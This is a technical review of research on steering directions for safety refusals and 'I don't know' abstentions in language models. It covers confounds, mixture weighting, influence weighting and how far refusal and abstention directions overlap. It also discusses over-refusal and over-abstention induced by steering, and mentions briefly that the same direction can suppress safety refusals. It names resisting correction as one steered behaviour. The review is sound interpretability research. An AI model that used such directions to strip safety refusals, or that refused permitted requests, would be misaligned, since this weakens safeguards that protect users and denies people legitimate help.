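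Both methods used 64 pairs per cause and the same 128 test pairs. In Qwen3-4B, directions from matched pairs steered more strongly than those from separate sets for all three causes, with or without step-by-step reasoning. They had a noticeable effect even at low steering strengths. Every direction had length 1, so the difference cannot come from longer vectors. One would expect this advantage if the directions from separate sets partly captured topic and style.

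However, the test may favour the matched pairs because the team built the evaluation questions in the same way. A typical test question on missing knowledge is an ordinary question with an invented name inserted. The matched direction came from questions like that, while the separate one came from questions written for a fictional world. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test on data built in other ways.

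This probably does not explain the whole difference. For missing knowledge and unclear queries, the answerable half of the test uses original questions that Kimi-K3 had not rewritten, taken from the same datasets as the separate baseline sets. The matched directions had a larger effect on those questions too. The safety result is harder to judge because Qwen3-4B already refused every harmful test request without steering. Adding a direction could therefore only change its response to the harmless requests, all of which Kimi-K3 had written.

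A larger effect is also not always better, because on answerable questions it means that adding the direction causes more over-abstention. The comparison therefore supports matched pairs for getting a stronger direction, but it is weaker evidence that the direction contains only caution. Testing on independently collected questions, such as those in AbstentionBench, would help settle both points.

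Templates also leave some confounds. Picking a front-door lock and drafting a weekly meal plan differ in topic as well as in harmfulness. Kimi-K3's rewriting is another possible confound, because the rewritten questions are always the cautious ones for missing knowledge and the baseline ones for safety. If the rewriting makes questions slightly unnatural, or if invented names tend to look unusual, that difference enters the average too.

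Rewriting a query to make it unclear often removes a detail, such as the year in "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*", so the cautious questions tend to be shorter and mention fewer years. In Kazei's data, by contrast, a recent year marks the questions on which the model abstains. Two directions both called "abstention" could therefore contain opposite information about dates.

### Why a classifier finds a different direction

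Confounds can also make two reasonable methods produce different directions from the same data. Kazei compared the 147 abstentions with the 402 wrong answers, using final-layer activations at the last token of the prompt. He computed the mean difference and also trained a probe to tell the two groups apart. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.46, so they are far from identical. They are still clearly related, since two random directions in this 2,048-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

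The main reason is that a classifier, unlike the mean difference, adjusts for the variation within each group. If the numbers vary independently, this means dividing each component of the mean difference by that component's variance within each group. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example, topic has a variance of 9 within each group and caution has a variance of 1.

| | Topic | Caution |
|---|---|---|
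| Mean difference | 1 | 4 |
| Variance within groups | 9 | 1 |
| Classifier direction | 1/9 = 0.11 | 4/1 = 4 |

The group averages differ by 1 on topic, but topic has a standard deviation of 3, so it is a weak predictor of which group a question belongs to. On caution, the averages differ by four standard deviations, which separates the groups almost perfectly. The classifier therefore gives almost no weight to topic, while the mean difference includes the whole topic component.

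In this example, the two directions are only 12 degrees apart because the topic component is small. A larger topic component could widen the angle to 53 degrees, the maximum for variances of 9 and 1. An angle of 63 degrees requires the largest variance to be at least 17 times the smallest. Variances in real activations often differ by more than that, so a 63-degree angle is not surprising.

Kazei's measurements fit this explanation. The mean difference had 96% of its length in the plane formed by the two directions along which the activations vary most, compared with 47% for the probe direction. The wrong answers are also widely spread in that plane.

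Kazei also passed each direction through the part of the model that turns final activations into scores for the next token, to see which words scored highest. The top ten tokens for the probe direction were all forms of "as", including Chinese equivalents, which matches the model's usual opening, "As of my knowledge cutoff". "As" also scored highest for the mean difference, but none of the other nine tokens in its top ten were in the probe's. They included words about the present, such as "current", "currently" and "present", and a Chinese phrase for "I don't have". Kazei takes this as a sign that the mean difference contains topic and date information that the probe direction mostly lacks.

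When only recent questions were compared, date words became dominant in the mean difference, and its similarity to the probe direction fell to 0.36. The share of recent questions was 100% in both groups, so a difference in that share can't explain the date words. The model may have abstained more often on questions about who holds a post now, which would be a confound that the split into recent and older questions misses. Words like "current" may also be part of the abstention itself, as in "I don't have current information". A list of favoured words isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

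The comparison also comes from the last layer of one small model, just before activations are converted into words. A direction from that layer is likely to reflect vocabulary more than one from the middle layers would, and Itai and colleagues found their useful effects in the middle layers.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The confounds so far are mostly accidents of the data, but harmfulness is a reason for refusing. In the usual contrast for safety refusal, the cautious set contains harmful requests that the model refuses, and the baseline set contains harmless requests that it answers. The sets differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the subtraction cannot separate the model's recognition of harm from its decision to decline.

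Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where the two do not coincide, such as harmless requests that the model refuses. They used two Llama chat models and a Qwen2 model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each model, they recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template that follows it, which is a fixed set of markers showing where the user's turn ends. Both positions carry information about the whole request because neither comes before its end.

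At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and, separately, for answered harmless ones. They then used cosine similarity to measure which average the answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones were closer to.

| Request | Model's reply | At the end of the request, resembles | At the end of the template, resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Refusal | Harmless requests | Refused requests |
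| Harmful | Answer | Harmful requests | Answered requests |

Activations at the end of the request mostly grouped by harmfulness. Those at the end of the template grouped by whether the model would refuse, though only in later layers in Llama 2. A model can therefore refuse a harmless request that its activations still represent as harmless, and the wording of the request may trigger some of these over-refusals.

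Zhao and colleagues then computed a mean-difference direction at each position. They compared activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request to get the harmfulness direction, and for refused and answered requests at the end of the template to get the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1. The choice of positions may explain part of this difference, because activations at a template marker can differ from those at the end of a sentence for reasons unrelated to safety. The harmful and harmless requests also came from separate datasets, so the harmfulness direction may partly reflect differences in topic and style.

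A steering experiment gives better evidence that the directions do different things, although adding either one could make the models refuse harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of these requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Refusals alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a direction represents harmfulness or refusal.

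The team appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, the correct reply is "No". When the team added the harmfulness direction, the model began to reply "Certainly" for harmless requests like this one, but when they added the refusal direction, it generally kept replying "No".

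The result for harmfulness is fairly convincing because the direction changed the model's answer to a question about harm. The result for refusal is less clear. "No" is a correct answer in this task, not a refusal, so the refusal direction may just make negative words more likely. Subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly", which fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues themselves suggest that the direction mainly encodes surface signals of refusal and leaves the judgement of harm unchanged.

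The choice of examples determines whether the direction captures harmfulness or refusal. If the model refuses every request in both sets, but one set is harmful and the other harmless, refusal cancels out and harmfulness remains. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a direction built this way may not produce refusals effectively. To isolate the decision to refuse, a researcher would need refused and answered requests that are equally harmful.

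Abstention raises the same issue. Itai and colleagues compare questions about invented things with questions about real ones, so their missing-knowledge direction can include both a lack of knowledge and a tendency to admit it. Kazei compares abstentions with wrong answers. The model failed to give the right answer in both groups, so much of the missing knowledge should cancel out, and the resulting direction is closer to the choice between abstaining and guessing.

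## How does the weight of "I don't know" examples change the direction?

A cautious set made up of replies in which a model declines to answer may include both safety refusals and abstentions such as "I don't know". The direction computed from the set depends on the share of each kind. No published experiment appears to have varied the share of "I don't know" examples and measured the effect, so the formulas and numbers below are original calculations based on the definition of the mean difference, except where the text credits a paper.

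### Averaging a mixed set

Suppose that examples of kind k make up a share wₖ of the cautious set, and that the shares add up to 1. The average over the whole set is the weighted average of the averages for each kind, so

direction = Σ wₖ·meanₖ − baseline mean = Σ wₖ·(meanₖ − baseline mean)

The second step works because the shares add up to 1. The difference in brackets, or the shift for kind k, is the direction a researcher would get from that kind alone. The mixed direction is the average of these shifts, weighted by their shares.

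In two dimensions, let the baseline average be (2, 0), the average for refusals (3, 4) and the average for "I don't know" replies (6, 1). Subtracting the baseline gives a shift of (1, 4) for refusals and (4, 1) for "I don't know" replies.

| Share of "I don't know" | Cautious average | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | (3, 4) | (1, 4) |
| 25% | (3.75, 3.25) | (1.75, 3.25) |
| 50% | (4.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
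| 100% | (6, 1) | (4, 1) |

The sizes of the cautious and baseline sets do not change the expected direction, because each set is averaged separately. A hundred cautious examples give the same expected direction with 100 baseline examples as with 1,000. The sizes affect only the sampling error. Splitting 200 examples 50 to 150 instead of evenly raises the typical error by about 15% if both groups vary equally.

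Some researchers subtract the full dataset's average from the cautious group's average, as Venhoff and colleagues did for expressions of uncertainty. If the dataset contains only the two groups and the cautious one makes up a share p of it, the resulting vector points the same way as the usual one but is (1 − p) times as long.

The formula assumes that both kinds of caution have the same baseline, but a researcher might compare refusals with answers to harmless requests, and "I don't know" replies with answers to trivia questions. The mixed direction is still the weighted average of the two shifts if the cautious and baseline sets contain the same proportions of requests and trivia. Pairing each cautious reply with a baseline answer of the same type guarantees this. If trivia makes up a quarter of the cautious set but half of the baseline set, the direction also contains a quarter of the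 difference between the two baselines, which is another case of the topic confound.

### How far the direction turns

How much the mix matters depends on how similar the two shifts already are. Scale both to length 1, and let c be their cosine similarity and w the weight of the "I don't know" examples. Then

similarity to the refusal shift = (1 − w + w·c)/L

similarity to the "I don't know" shift = (w + (1 − w)·c)/L

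where L = √((1 − w)² + w² + 2w(1 − w)c) is the length of the mixed direction.

The table uses two values of c. The lower, 0.19, is the similarity that Itai and colleagues found between their missing-knowledge and safety directions in Qwen3-4B, each taken from its most effective layer. The higher, 0.75, represents two kinds of caution that overlap strongly.

| c | Weight of "I don't know" | Similarity to refusal | Similarity to "I don't know" |
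|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

With c = 0.19, a weight of 0.25 barely turns the direction away from the refusal shift but more than doubles its similarity to the "I don't know" shift. If the researcher scales the mixed direction to length 1, each similarity is also the distance that one unit of steering strength moves the activations along that shift. At a strength of 16, movement along the "I don't know" shift rises from 3.0 to 7.5 units, while movement along the refusal shift falls only from 16 to 15.3. A researcher who counts only safety refusals could easily miss the change.

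With c = 0.75, the mix matters much less, because a direction computed from refusals alone already points mostly toward "I don't know". Giving the two kinds of examples equal weight only raises the similarity from 0.75 to 0.94.

A mixed direction is also a compromise. Im and Li note that the vector that minimises the average error need not be best for every example. Without steering, the baseline average is at distance 1 from both the refusal average and the "I don't know" average. With c = 0.19 and a weight of 0.25, adding the unscaled mixed direction reduces the distance to the refusal average to 0.32, but the distance to the "I don't know" average only to 0.95. At equal weights, both distances fall to 0.64.

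### Unequal lengths

In practice the shifts may have different lengths, and a longer shift counts for more. If the "I don't know" shift is twice as long as the refusal shift and has a weight of 0.25, the two contribute in the ratio 0.25 × 2 to 0.75 × 1, or 0.5 to 0.75. That gives the same direction as two shifts of equal length with a weight of 0.4 on "I don't know":

effective weight = (0.25 × 2)/(0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1) = 0.4

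With c = 0.19, the direction's similarity to refusal falls from 0.96 to 0.86, and its similarity to "I don't know" rises from 0.47 to 0.66. The two kinds of examples would contribute equally if "I don't know" had a weight of only one third.

How much each kind of example contributes therefore depends on the length of its shift as well as its share of the dataset. These lengths vary between layers, so the same dataset can produce a different mix at each layer. To prevent this, a researcher can compute each kind's shift separately, scale both to length 1 and combine them with the chosen weights. The researcher can then try other weights without running the examples through the model again. However, sampling error makes a shift computed from few examples look longer than it is, so scaling it to length 1 shrinks the part that represents caution as well as the noise.

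### The cost in noise

If a dataset contains few "I don't know" examples, a researcher can give each one more weight, but this makes the average noisier. The effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average with the same sampling error:

effective sample size = 1/Σ wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the weight of example i, and the weights add up to 1. With 64 equally weighted examples, the effective sample size is 64. Suppose instead that 8 of the 64 are "I don't know" replies and together carry half the weight. Each of those 8 has a weight of 1/16, and each of the other 56 has a weight of 1/112, so

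effective sample size = 1/(8 × (1/16)² + 56 × (1/112)²) = 28

The typical error of the cautious average rises by about 51%, assuming both kinds of examples vary equally around their own averages. The 8 "I don't know" examples now contribute seven eighths of the cautious average's variance, so a topic that several of them happen to share can easily become a confound.

Copying the 8 examples until there are 56 gives exactly the same weights and effective sample size. New examples are much more useful. With 15 more "I don't know" replies, for 23 in total, the two kinds can have equal weight with an effective sample size of 65.

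The noisier direction may also need a lower steering coefficient. Vectors from small datasets did in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, although that study varied the number of examples, not their weights.

### Evidence from mixed datasets

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. They computed mean-difference vectors from 800 pairs of responses and replaced up to 40% of the pairs. They steered three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters toward six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth, but did not test refusal or abstention.

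Replacing 10% to 20% of the pairs usually had little effect on steering toward the intended behaviour, but larger shares could have a strong effect. The mixture formula helps explain the differences between the three kinds of replacement that the team tried:

- **Random strings of characters.** These add roughly the same average to both sets, so their shift is close to zero. They should shorten the vector without turning it much, which is what the team observed.
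- **Pairs with their labels swapped.** These have the opposite shift, so swapping a share w leaves 1 − 2w of the original length. That is 60% when w is 20%, and 20% when w is 40%. The team found that swapping made the vector much shorter but hardly turned it.
- **Pairs for another behaviour.** These turned the vector toward the other behaviour. Coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction had a cosine similarity of −0.67. If their shifts have equal length, the formula gives a similarity to the original direction of 0.98 at a 20% share and 0.75 at 40%.

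Adding pairs for an opposing behaviour generally weakened steering toward the original behaviour and strengthened the added one. When the two behaviours were similar, the effects were smaller and less consistent, and the added pairs sometimes improved steering toward the original behaviour. Turning a vector toward a behaviour usually strengthens it, but in some tests on the two larger models, the added behaviour did not become stronger.

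Anderson and colleagues warn that an added behaviour may go unnoticed because it has so little effect on steering toward the original one. The same could happen if a few "I don't know" replies are mixed into a set of refusals. More data with the same mix would not help. When the team repeated two of the tests with about ten times as many pairs, the results varied less between runs but were otherwise much the same.

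They also tried replacing the ordinary average with one that gives less weight to examples far from the centre of the group. This often reduced the effect of the replaced pairs. But when the added behaviour was similar to the original one, the method sometimes treated the original examples as the outliers and turned the vector further toward the added behaviour. If a set contained a few "I don't know" replies, such a method would probably give them less weight than their share of the set. That would be useful if they were there by mistake, but not if the researcher wanted the direction to cover both kinds of caution.

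It is also uncertain how much turning the direction affects refusals and abstentions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed refusal directions from 11 sets of examples in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Although the directions differed, steering along them had broadly similar effects on refusal and over-refusal rates. The style of the refusals varied more. Son and colleagues illustrate the same point with a matched pair of prompts. Adding the part of a direction specific to missing knowledge made the replies refer more to missing knowledge, while adding the part specific to safety made them refer more to safety. This is only one example, but it suggests that an experiment varying the weight of "I don't know" examples should record the reason a model gives for declining as well as how often it declines.

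### In the cautious set, in the baseline set, or left out

A researcher computing a refusal direction has to decide how to treat "I don't know" replies. Let r be the shift from ordinary answers to refusals, and u the shift from ordinary answers to "I don't know" replies.

If a share w of the replies in the cautious set are "I don't know", the direction is (1 − w)·r + w·u. If the baseline set contains that share instead, its average moves by w·u, and subtracting that average gives r − w·u. If both sets contain the share w, the "I don't know" parts cancel and leave (1 − w)·r, which points the same way as r.

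*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for a different problem, in which some examples come from outside the model's training data. The error in each set's average is the share of outside examples times their average offset. The error in the steering vector is the difference between the two sets' errors.

For unit shifts and a share of 25%, placement changes the similarities as follows:

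| Placement of "I don't know" | Direction | Refusal and "I don't know" similarity, c = 0.19 | Refusal and "I don't know" similarity, c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | r | 1.00 and 0.19 | 1.00 and 0.75 |
| Cautious set | 0.75r + 0.25u | 0.96 and 0.47 | 0.98 and 0.85 |
| Baseline set | r − 0.25u | 0.97 and −0.06 | 0.98 and 0.60 |
| Both sets | 0.75r | 1.00 and 0.19 | 1.00 and 0.75 |

If "I don't know" replies are left out, the similarity is still c, so the direction may still affect abstention. Putting some in the baseline set reduces the similarity, which reaches zero when their share equals c and becomes negative above that. With c = 0.19 and half the baseline set made up of "I don't know" replies, the similarity is −0.30. Adding that direction could make a model refuse more requests but also guess when it would otherwise have said "I don't know".

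"I don't know" replies can also end up in a set by accident when a researcher sorts responses with an automatic classifier. A classifier that counts every non-answer as a refusal puts them in the cautious set, while one that only detects phrases about safety puts them in the baseline set with the ordinary answers. The two classifiers would produce different directions from the same responses, even if they labeled every safety refusal the same way.

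Imperfect filtering can still help. Bodin and colleagues give an example in which half of the examples are unwanted and a filter keeps 80% of the wanted ones and 10% of the unwanted ones. Unwanted examples then make up 11% of what remains, and the error in the average falls to 22% of its original size. This calculation assumes that, within each kind, the filter is equally likely to keep typical and unusual examples. A phrase search might not meet this condition, because it would miss abstentions with unusual wording.

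### Truthfulness and non-answers

The problem of placement also arises in research on truthfulness, which can count "I don't know" as a success because the reply states nothing false about the question.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) steered LLaMA-7B toward truthful answers and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that check whether models repeat common human falsehoods. A model that replied "I have no comment" to every question could score 1 for truthfulness but would score 0 for informativeness. To avoid rewarding this, the main score multiplies the two, so the model would get 0 overall.

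Models with different truthfulness and informativeness can have the same product. A model with a truthfulness of 0.8 and an informativeness of 0.5 scores 0.4, as does a model with the values reversed. Reporting both values lets readers tell whether steering improved the answers or reduced their number. The values also depend on the judge. Compared with human evaluation, the automatic judge in this study slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

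A better score does not fix the direction itself. If non-answers make up a share w of the truthful examples and the baseline set contains only false answers, then

direction = (1 − w)·(true answers − false answers) + w·(non-answers − false answers)

where each term in brackets is a difference between averages. The second term can push the model toward withholding answers even on questions that it would have answered correctly. Removing the non-answers from the truthful examples removes that term, although the first may still overlap with abstention.

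Later work did not always separate answers from non-answers. Kannan (2024), in *A Timeline and Analysis for Representation Plasticity in Large Language Models*, steered two GPT-2 models toward honesty during fine-tuning by adding a vector when computing the training loss. Kannan scored each reply to 100 trivia questions by its similarity to the expected answer, but gave every "I don't know" reply a perfect score of 1. The best average for the smaller model was 0.579, compared with 0.202 without steering. Replacing about 47 average-scoring replies with "I don't know" would produce the same rise. Kannan does not report how many replies were non-answers, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the answers improved.

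*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) found a similar problem in steering against social bias. The test includes ambiguous questions, for which "unknown" is correct, and questions whose context determines the answer. Across six categories, steering changed the model's answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of the ambiguous questions and 20.8% of the others. For questions about religion, the figures were 79.6% and 83.2%, and accuracy on those whose context determines the answer fell from 48.4% to 8.4%.

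The bias score improved because the model stopped answering questions it should have answered. Instructing the model to abstain had a similar effect without any steering. On questions about age, the instruction raised the share of "unknown" answers from 2.1% to 23.4% and lowered the stereotype rate from 52.1% to 32.4%. A lower bias score is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents fairness unless the rate of "unknown" answers stays about the same.

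### Why weights do not make abstention selective

Changing the weight of "I don't know" examples changes how strongly the direction points toward abstention. It does not make the model better at choosing when to abstain, because steering adds the same vector to the activations for every question. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) steered models with an unanswerability direction while they answered questions about short texts. At a strength of 2, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of the answerable ones. A strength of −2 lowered these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. The prompt told the models that they could abstain, so steering may have less effect without that instruction.

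Fine-tuning a model on "I don't know" answers is an analogy for steering, not evidence about it. Suppose that 30% of the training answers are "I don't know" and that the model cannot tell which questions call for them. Its training loss is lowest if it gives "I don't know" a probability of 30% on every question, including those it could answer correctly. A higher share of such answers would then cause more over-abstention. The analogy is imperfect because the corresponding ratio in steering, the size of the cautious set relative to the baseline set, does not change the expected steering direction. The researcher controls the overall push toward abstention through the steering strength. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to abstain only on certain questions if it can recognise them.

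### Weighting examples by influence

So far, every example of a kind has had the same weight. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, published in October, give each example its own weight, based on an estimate of how much it contributes to the model's representation of a concept. They compute the weights in four steps:

1. Define the concept with short text openings, each of which has one continuation that expresses the concept and one that does not. The concept score is the log-probability per token of the first continuation minus that of the second.
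2. For each example in the concept set, estimate how the concept score would change if the model trained slightly more on that example. This is the example's influence.
3. Standardise the influence values within each layer, by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. Convert the standardised values zᵢ into positive weights that add up to 1.

The estimate in the second step is

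influence = −qᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the model's loss on the example, and q is the average gradient of the concept score, after scaling each opening's gradient to length 1. The matrix G describes how much small parameter changes would alter the model's other predictions, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. An example has high influence if training the model on it would strengthen the concept without changing its other predictions much.

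The fourth step uses the formula

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where τ is called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the most influential examples, and a high one makes the weights nearly equal. For three examples with standardised values of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the weights are:

| Temperature | Weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 1.0 |
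| 1 | 0.72, 0.21, 0.06 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.42, 0.33, 0.26 | 2.9 |

Dixon and colleagues also measured the effective sample size, which stayed between 10 and 100 in the middle layers with 1,000 toxic and non-toxic comments. They consider this a good compromise, but it is a loss of at least 90%, so the gain from better examples has to outweigh the extra noise.

The method does not subtract one average from another. For each number in the activations, it fits a formula of the form αx + β that moves the baseline values toward the weighted concept values. This can change how widely the values are spread as well as their average. The team tested a version that fits each layer separately (AcT) and one that fits all layers together (LinEAS), with and without influence weights:

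| Measure | Fitting method | Gemma-2-2B, without → with weights | Llama-3.2-3B, without → with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | AcT | 8.3% → 3.1% | 25.7% → 17.7% |
| Toxic continuations | LinEAS | 9.5% → 1.8% | 10.1% → 5.2% |
| MMLU accuracy after toxicity steering | AcT | 52.4% → 43.8% | 51.7% → 27.6% |
| MMLU accuracy after toxicity steering | LinEAS | 52.0% → 52.0% | 55.4% → 55.4% |
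| TruthfulQA, probability on true answers | AcT | 40.0% → 48.2% | 44.7% → 47.4% |
| TruthfulQA, probability on true answers | LinEAS | 35.3% → 35.6% | 40.2% → 40.1% |

The weighted AcT method reduced Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to near the 25% expected from guessing. It also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity (lower is better) from 32 to 52 in Gemma and from 26 to 35 in Llama. The weighted LinEAS method reduced toxicity without lowering MMLU accuracy, the strongest result for influence weighting.

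The TruthfulQA results, which come from 1,024 pairs, are less convincing. With weighting, AcT's share of correct choices fell from 25.6% to 25.5% in Gemma and from 28.4% to 26.4% in Llama. With only 32 pairs, the share rose by about three percentage points in both models.

Dixon and colleagues did not test refusal or abstention. They scored fixed answer options on TruthfulQA, so they could not tell whether steering made the models withhold answers in free text.

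Applying influence weights to a mixed cautious set could also change the total weight of the "I don't know" examples, and that total could differ between layers. If the continuations in the first step expressed only safety refusals, "I don't know" examples would probably have low influence and lose most of their weight. A researcher could avoid this by first fixing the total weight of each kind of example, then using influence only to divide that weight within each kind.

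## Do safety refusals and "I don't know" answers share a direction?

A direction computed from safety refusals usually overlaps partly with one computed from "I don't know" answers, and steering along either can change both behaviours. Published cosine similarities between the two directions range from 0.19 to 0.79, and much of that variation probably comes from differences in the prompts and layers used.

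### The single-direction claim

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions from four collections with everyday instructions from Alpaca. They used 128 of each to compute candidate directions and 32 of each to choose among them. Each candidate was the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and everyday instructions, measured at one layer and one chat-template token after the instruction. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

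Researchers computed a refusal vector for each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, then added it while the model responded to 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse these instructions, which they normally answered. Intervening on the same direction can also suppress safety refusals.

The experiment shows that one direction is enough to produce refusals. The team kept only the best candidate from its search, so other directions might produce them too. The experiment also doesn't show whether "I don't know" answers share this direction. Every cautious example was a harmful instruction, so the direction could represent declining in general, declining on safety grounds, or harm.

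### Matched questions about knowledge and safety

Son and colleagues tested the overlap directly with groups of four questions. One group asks how to find a phone number:

| Ground for declining | The model should decline | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The number of Zane Carter, a character in a novel | The number of the Library of Congress |
| Safety | The number of a woman in the user's apartment building | The number of the building's management office |

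The four questions in each group use nearly the same wording. Language models wrote and checked most of the material. The team kept a group only if all six test models declined the first two questions and answered the other two. That left 213 groups on 20 topics, including forged documents, exam cheating and medical advice.

The six models were three chat models (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus a version of each that the team had trained further, first to abstain and then to refuse. For every layer, the team computed one direction for missing knowledge and one for safety. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, a quarter to half of the way through the layers, and stayed fairly high afterwards.

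Similarity was slightly lower in the retrained models than in the originals (0.75 against 0.79 for Llama), so the extra training did not create the overlap. In two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, similarity was 0.78 and 0.72. A second set of 125 matched examples, based on the over-refusal test XSTest, gave 0.76 in Qwen3.5-9B.

These figures are maxima, because the team picked each layer for its high similarity. A confound may also raise them. The instructions for writing the answerable questions recommended public institutions for both kinds, and in the phone number example both answerable questions are about an organisation rather than a person. Both directions may therefore include a difference between institutions and other targets that is unrelated to declining.

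A rough calculation shows how large this confound would have to be. Suppose that the cautious parts of the two directions have length 1 and a true similarity of c, and that both directions also contain the same unrelated part of length s, at right angles to the rest. Then

measured similarity = (c + s²)/(1 + s²)

If c were 0.19, s would have to be 1.5 to produce a measured similarity of 0.75, which would make the unrelated part longer than the cautious part. A confound could well inflate the similarity, but it would have to be very large to explain all of it.

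Son and colleagues checked whether shared wording explained the result. In every layer, activations for the two questions that call for declining were less similar to each other than activations for the two answerable ones, which makes shared wording an unlikely explanation. However, the check compared activations rather than the differences between them, so it could not detect a shared contrast with institutions.

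### The common component

The team also split each direction into a part common to both and a remainder. They scaled both directions to length 1 and used the direction halfway between them as the common direction. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39, so they concluded that the common part dominates.

These numbers add no evidence beyond the cosine similarity. The common direction bisects the angle between the two, so for a similarity of c

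common part = √((1 + c)/2)

remainder = √((1 − c)/2)

| Cosine similarity | Angle | Common part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.19 | 79° | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 46° | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 0.79 | 38° | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Two unrelated directions would still have a "common part" of 0.71. A value of 0.92 is well above that, but it is much weaker evidence of a shared direction than it would be if the baseline were zero.

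The team took the part of the final-layer direction specific to missing knowledge and measured how far each kind of question moved the activations along it. The two kinds barely differed through most of the network, then separated in the last few layers. To interpret the final-layer directions, the team converted them into scores for words. The common direction favoured "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions had "presently" at one end and "illegal" and "privacy" at the other.

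Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to declining and later settles on the grounds. The vocabulary fits that account. But a model also prepares its next word in the last layers, so the split there may only reflect how the decision is phrased, and the model may have represented the grounds earlier in another form. They also did not scale the movements to equal length across layers, so longer differences in late layers could make the split look sharper.

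### Transfer between probes

Cosine similarity is symmetric, but a probe trained on one kind of question may not work equally well on the other. Son and colleagues trained probes to separate questions that call for declining from answerable ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy in the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Missing knowledge | 95–96% |
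| Safety | Safety | 82–86% |
| Safety | Missing knowledge | 80–86% |
| Missing knowledge | Safety | 58–63% |

Son and colleagues found the same imbalance in the two newer models, on the XSTest questions, and when they reversed the order of the extra training. They infer that safety refusals depend more on the shared component, while abstention depends more on its own signals.

The knowledge questions are easier to classify, which explains part of the imbalance but not most of it. For the original Llama model, the safety probe achieved 78% of the knowledge probe's gain over guessing on knowledge questions, while the knowledge probe achieved only 28% of the safety probe's gain on safety questions.

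The imbalance may also arise because a probe uses whichever cue best separates its training groups. Invented names may be such a good cue for missing knowledge that the probe learns little else, and that cue is useless for a question about a neighbour. The safety questions may have no equally simple cue, so the probe would have to use broader signals. The imbalance already appears in early layers, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the result is better evidence of what a probe can detect than of how the model decides.

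Steering gives more direct evidence about the model's behaviour. Adding either direction made the retrained models decline more of both kinds of answerable question. The effect was strong in Llama, moderate in Qwen and weak in Gemma. The team used random directions as a control. However, they steered at the layer where the two directions were most alike. With a similarity of 0.75, a push of 20 units along one direction moves the activations 15 units along the other, so an effect on both kinds of question is expected there.

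### Eleven categories of declining

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared more types of requests that models should decline, but none of its 11 categories isolates missing knowledge. Seven concern safety, content policy or professional advice. The other four are incomplete requests, requests with no determinate answer, requests beyond the model's abilities, and requests that treat the model as a person. For each category, the team subtracted the average activation for 32 harmless prompts from the average for 32 prompts that the model should decline.

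In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine similarities between directions for different categories ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Hate speech and assistance with crimes had the most similar directions. Sampling error explains little of the variation, because repeated samples from the same category gave directions with average similarities above 0.95. The safety and policy categories formed one cluster, and the other four formed another.

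The shared baseline may explain much of the typical similarity. The harmless prompts came from the WildGuardMix dataset for every category except the one from XSTest, and directions measured from the same baseline share whatever is peculiar to it. If the averages for two cautious sets and the baseline are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the baseline are then 60 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.5, whatever the prompts are about.

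The published similarities support this suspicion. Two of the safety directions each compare cautious and harmless prompts from a single dataset, WildGuardMix for one and XSTest for the other. Their similarities with the four non-safety directions range from −0.06 to 0.31 and average 0.18. The other five safety and policy directions compare cautious prompts from one dataset with harmless prompts from another. Their similarities with the same four directions range from 0.33 to 0.72 and average 0.51. The overlap between safety and other reasons for declining therefore looks much smaller when the cautious and harmless prompts come from the same dataset, though the baseline may not explain the whole gap because the datasets also differ in content.

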